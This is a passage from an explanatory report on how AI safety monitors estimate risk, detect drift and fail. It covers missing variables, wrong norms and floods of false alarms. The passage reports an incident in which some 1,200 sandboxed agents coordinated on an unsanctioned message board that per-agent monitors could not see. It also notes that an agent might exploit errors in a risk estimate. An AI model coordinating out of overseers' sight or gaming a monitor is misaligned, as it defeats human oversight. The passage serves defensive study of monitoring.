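2. If the average gap is below a chosen limit, learning stops.
3. Otherwise, the program collects more runs that resemble the sequences with wide gaps, updates the ranges and repeats the test.

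In the stove example, the gap is 0.56 − 0.22 = 0.34. In a simulation of two robots, this targeted sampling cut the learning time from about 220 seconds to 110, though in an airport simulation it made little difference to accuracy. The stopping rule measures only how narrow the range of answers is, so it can't detect when that range is around the wrong value.

In the tests, the interval models' risk estimates were still nearly always cautious. Skurka and colleagues compared each monitor with an ideal one that has the true probabilities but receives only the same readings. On a robot simulation with 1,001 states, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk in almost half of the sequences, mostly by a small amount. The interval model almost never did, and its false-alarm rate was close to the ideal monitor's. The difference was larger on a simulation with places the system rarely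 visits, where the ordinary model rated some very dangerous sequences as low-risk. Two methods that predict danger directly from readings, without a model of the system, were less accurate. On the two largest airport simulations, each with more than 10,000 states, no method performed nearly as well as the ideal monitor.

### The worst plausible theory

An interval model varies the numbers but keeps one set of states and moves. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, allow for uncertainty about the whole theory of how the world works. They compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. Averaging the members' estimates of risk can give a figure that is far too low if the correct member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, but a member with an implausible theory then has as much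 influence as anyone else. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible given the data.

By Bayes' rule, a theory's plausibility is proportional to its plausibility before the data multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. Suppose three theories started out equally plausible and now stand like this:

| Theory | Plausibility | Risk it predicts for an action |
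|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The weighted average risk is about 0.05, so a monitor with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. The cautious rule goes down the list and keeps each theory whose plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of that theory and all those above it. With α = 0.1, theory C needs a plausibility of at least 0.1 to stay, so it drops out and the reported risk is 0.05. With α = 0.01, C stays, the reported risk is 0.60 and the monitor blocks the action.

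The choice of α depends on how often the monitor may be wrong. The true theory produced the data, so its plausibility rarely falls far. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its starting value. It follows that if

α < δ × (starting plausibility of the true theory)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays on the list and the reported risk is never too low. For three equally plausible theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.017, so the monitor has to take theory C seriously. With a million equally plausible theories, α must be below 0.00000005. At that level, some surviving theory will probably predict disaster for almost any action. And if the true theory was never among the candidates, its starting plausibility is zero and there is no guarantee at all.

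Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated gambler who chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds. Higher payouts are better, but any payout above a fixed amount makes the machine explode, which kills the gambler and ends the game. There are 1,024 theories about how a machine's visible features determine its payouts. The rule's guarantee holds, but with α close to zero the rule rejected almost every action. The gambler rarely died but gave up nearly all its winnings. With α close to 1, the rule rejected few actions and usually underestimated the danger of machines that had a 50% chance of exploding. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

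A risk limit per action can also be too high for a long task. In the same experiment, one monitor had access to the true theory, and many gamblers still died when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 0.1. If every action carries a risk of 0.1, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93%.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues place their bound within Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. The programme requires a model of the world, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action would lead to such an outcome. The bound is a candidate for the verifier. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open question whether and how the programme can succeed.

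Scientist AI is a more specific proposal from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system that estimates how likely events are and has no goals of its own. Its training rewards hypotheses that explain the data, and never rewards the real-world effects of an answer. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain human writing without imitating it. A guardrail withholds any answer that the system judges too risky.

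The accompanying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), makes separate arguments for the predictor's accuracy and safety. According to LawZero, it shows that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The argument is mathematical and concerns a design. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the researchers are still building the system, which they also intend as a guardrail for other AI systems. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada has committed C$150 million to the project and Germany has promised €100 million.

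A guardrail of this kind may not be readable. Exact calculations over all plausible theories would take far too long, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate them. People could then read the risk limit, but not the model that estimates the risk. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to be sure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in the estimate.

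### Drift

Even accurate ranges go out of date. A software update may change how an agent behaves, or a hospital may start admitting different patients. Regular tests can check whether the system still fits its model, but repeating them makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on 20 independent sets of data, has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

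*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with imaginary bets. The monitor starts with 1 unit of money and bets all its money at each step. The bets are fair, meaning that the average payoff per unit staked is at most 1 under every probability the model allows. If the model is right, the monitor therefore makes no profit on average. The chance that it ever turns 1 unit into 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise stopping at 20 would make a profit on average. The monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 20 units, so the false-alarm rate for the whole run is at most 5%, however long the run lasts and however often anyone checks.

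For example, a robot moves along a line of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the robot slips to the left. One fair bet multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. Its best average payoff under the model is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

Suppose a wind raises the true success rate to 0.95. The logarithm of the monitor's money grows by about 0.045 per step, and the monitor reaches 20 units after about 67 steps. A bet that paid 1.18 for a success and nothing for a slip would have a higher average payoff in the wind, but the first slip would leave the monitor with no money.

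In practice, the monitor doesn't know about the wind and has to learn how to bet. Kurečka and colleagues compared several ways of learning on a line of 13 cells, with a robot that usually tries to go left:

| Information behind the bets | Average steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Each combination of cell and move separately | 2,100 |
| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
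| The robot's position before and after the move | 350 |
| The true wind, known in advance | 130 |

A monitor can also miss a change completely if it checks the wrong information. Suppose the robot tries to go left and right equally often, and the wind makes it slip in 5% of its moves to the right and 45% of its moves to the left. Overall, it slips 25% of the time, as the model predicts. A monitor that checks only whether events with a predicted probability of 25% happen 25% of the time would not detect the wind.

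Kurečka and colleagues tested 925 combinations of system and model. Whenever the model was right, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Their general-purpose monitor, which combines 300 betting strategies, missed 5.0% of the mismatches that a monitor with full knowledge detected. Two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

In these tests, the model was wrong from the first step, but drift may begin after the model has fit for a long time. If the true success rate is 0.75 at first, a monitor that always places the bet above loses about 15% of its money per step. After 100 such steps, it would need about 420 windy steps, instead of 67, to raise an alarm. It can avoid most of this loss by not betting whenever its own estimate lies within the model's range, as Kurečka and colleagues' preferred method does.

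An alarm shows that the system no longer fits the model, but not whether the system or the model should change. If an update has made an agent more reckless, and engineers respond by relearning the model from its new behaviour, the reckless behaviour will become part of the reference model and the alarm will stop.

### Missing variables

If the reference model has no variable for a fact, the monitor can't flag problems that depend on that fact. The penicillin network has variables for infection and allergy but none for the patient's other medicines. If one of those medicines interacts dangerously with penicillin, the network still gives penicillin a probability of 0.9 for an infected patient without an allergy, and the monitor raises no flag. Widening the ranges for the existing probabilities doesn't add the missing variable.

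Agents can also do things that nobody thought to list. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned "message board" during a test. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number at about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A monitor whose predicates describe only what a single agent does with its own files and tools has no state for "this agent is exchanging messages with others", so each agent could look normal to it while the group did something that nobody had allowed.

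Skurka and colleagues measured the effect of missing variables by hiding some of them from the learning program, which removes the guarantee that the ranges approach the truth. The interval monitor remained cautious on most of the simulations. On snakes and ladders, however, it underestimated many risks and, at some thresholds, missed more dangers than the ideal monitor, though it still did better than the ordinary model. So a missing variable doesn't always make a monitor unsafe, but the ranges don't show when it does.

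Designers have two partial remedies for an incomplete reference model. They can list what is allowed and flag everything else, such as connections to computers that aren't on an approved list. This catches unforeseen actions only if the monitor can observe them, and it also flags harmless ones that nobody listed. Designers can also use a drift test, which may detect a hidden fact through its effects on the facts the model tracks. For example, if agents that exchange messages also open files in an unusual order, the test may detect that the model no longer fits. No test on the tracked facts can reveal messages that leave those facts unchanged.

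### Wrong norms

A normative model can have accurate probabilities and all the right variables and still specify the wrong behaviour. Suppose a benefits office builds the kind of network that Leonelli proposes, and someone enters a minimum of 24 months of contributions where the law requires 12. The system then refuses an applicant with 18 months. The trace correctly shows her 18 months, the comparison with the minimum and the resulting low probability of eligibility, and each step follows from the one before. A drift test doesn't detect the error either, because the system behaves as the model specifies.

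Leonelli warns that people may trust such a trace more than a language model's bare answer, because the trace is structured and open to audit. He offers no experiment to support this, but it is plausible, since the physicians who received a language model's advice were much less likely to resist a wrong answer when it came with a citation. Similarly, an official who sees five correct steps may not think to check the number the office supplied.

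Learning the network from past decisions wouldn't prevent the error, because the resulting descriptive model would copy any wrongful refusals. According to Leonelli, such a model may match the law in most cases but depart from it in the unusual ones that matter most. A change in the law can cause the same kind of error, since a network that was correct last year may now apply a repealed rule.

The best remedy is the network's readability. A lawyer who knows the rule can find the 24, which nobody could do in a neural network, and correcting it corrects every later decision. But somebody with the right knowledge has to look. Reviewing the records for recurring conflicts won't reveal a rule that is wrong but consistent. Appeals, or test cases written by someone outside the project, are more likely to reveal it.

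When a rule is ambiguous, the system can keep several readings. Bengio and colleagues propose treating each as a theory with its own plausibility, so that the system doesn't commit to a mistaken one. If "income" could mean income before or after tax, a cautious monitor would approve a refusal only if both readings support it. But more data can't always show which reading is right. One theory might define harm as what happens to people, and another as what the records show. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate.

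### One real flag in a hundred

Even a monitor with a good reference model can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor detects 99% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of a million outputs:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 100 | 99 |
| Good outputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| *Total* | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are real, or about one in a hundred. If b is the share of bad outputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

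Pr(bad given flag) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Better detection hardly helps. Even with d at 100%, there would be 100 real flags and 9,999 false ones. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Cautious methods tend to raise this rate, because a monitor that reports the highest plausible risk flags more harmless outputs.

At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 840 hours to review the 10,098 flags, or roughly eight and a half hours for every bad output found. That may be worthwhile if a bad output can kill a patient, but a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too.

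A second check on the flagged outputs can reduce the work. If it has the same error rates but errs independently, it confirms 98 of the 99 bad outputs and only about 100 of the 9,999 good ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. A second monitor that uses the same reference model wouldn't achieve this, because it would make the same mistakes.
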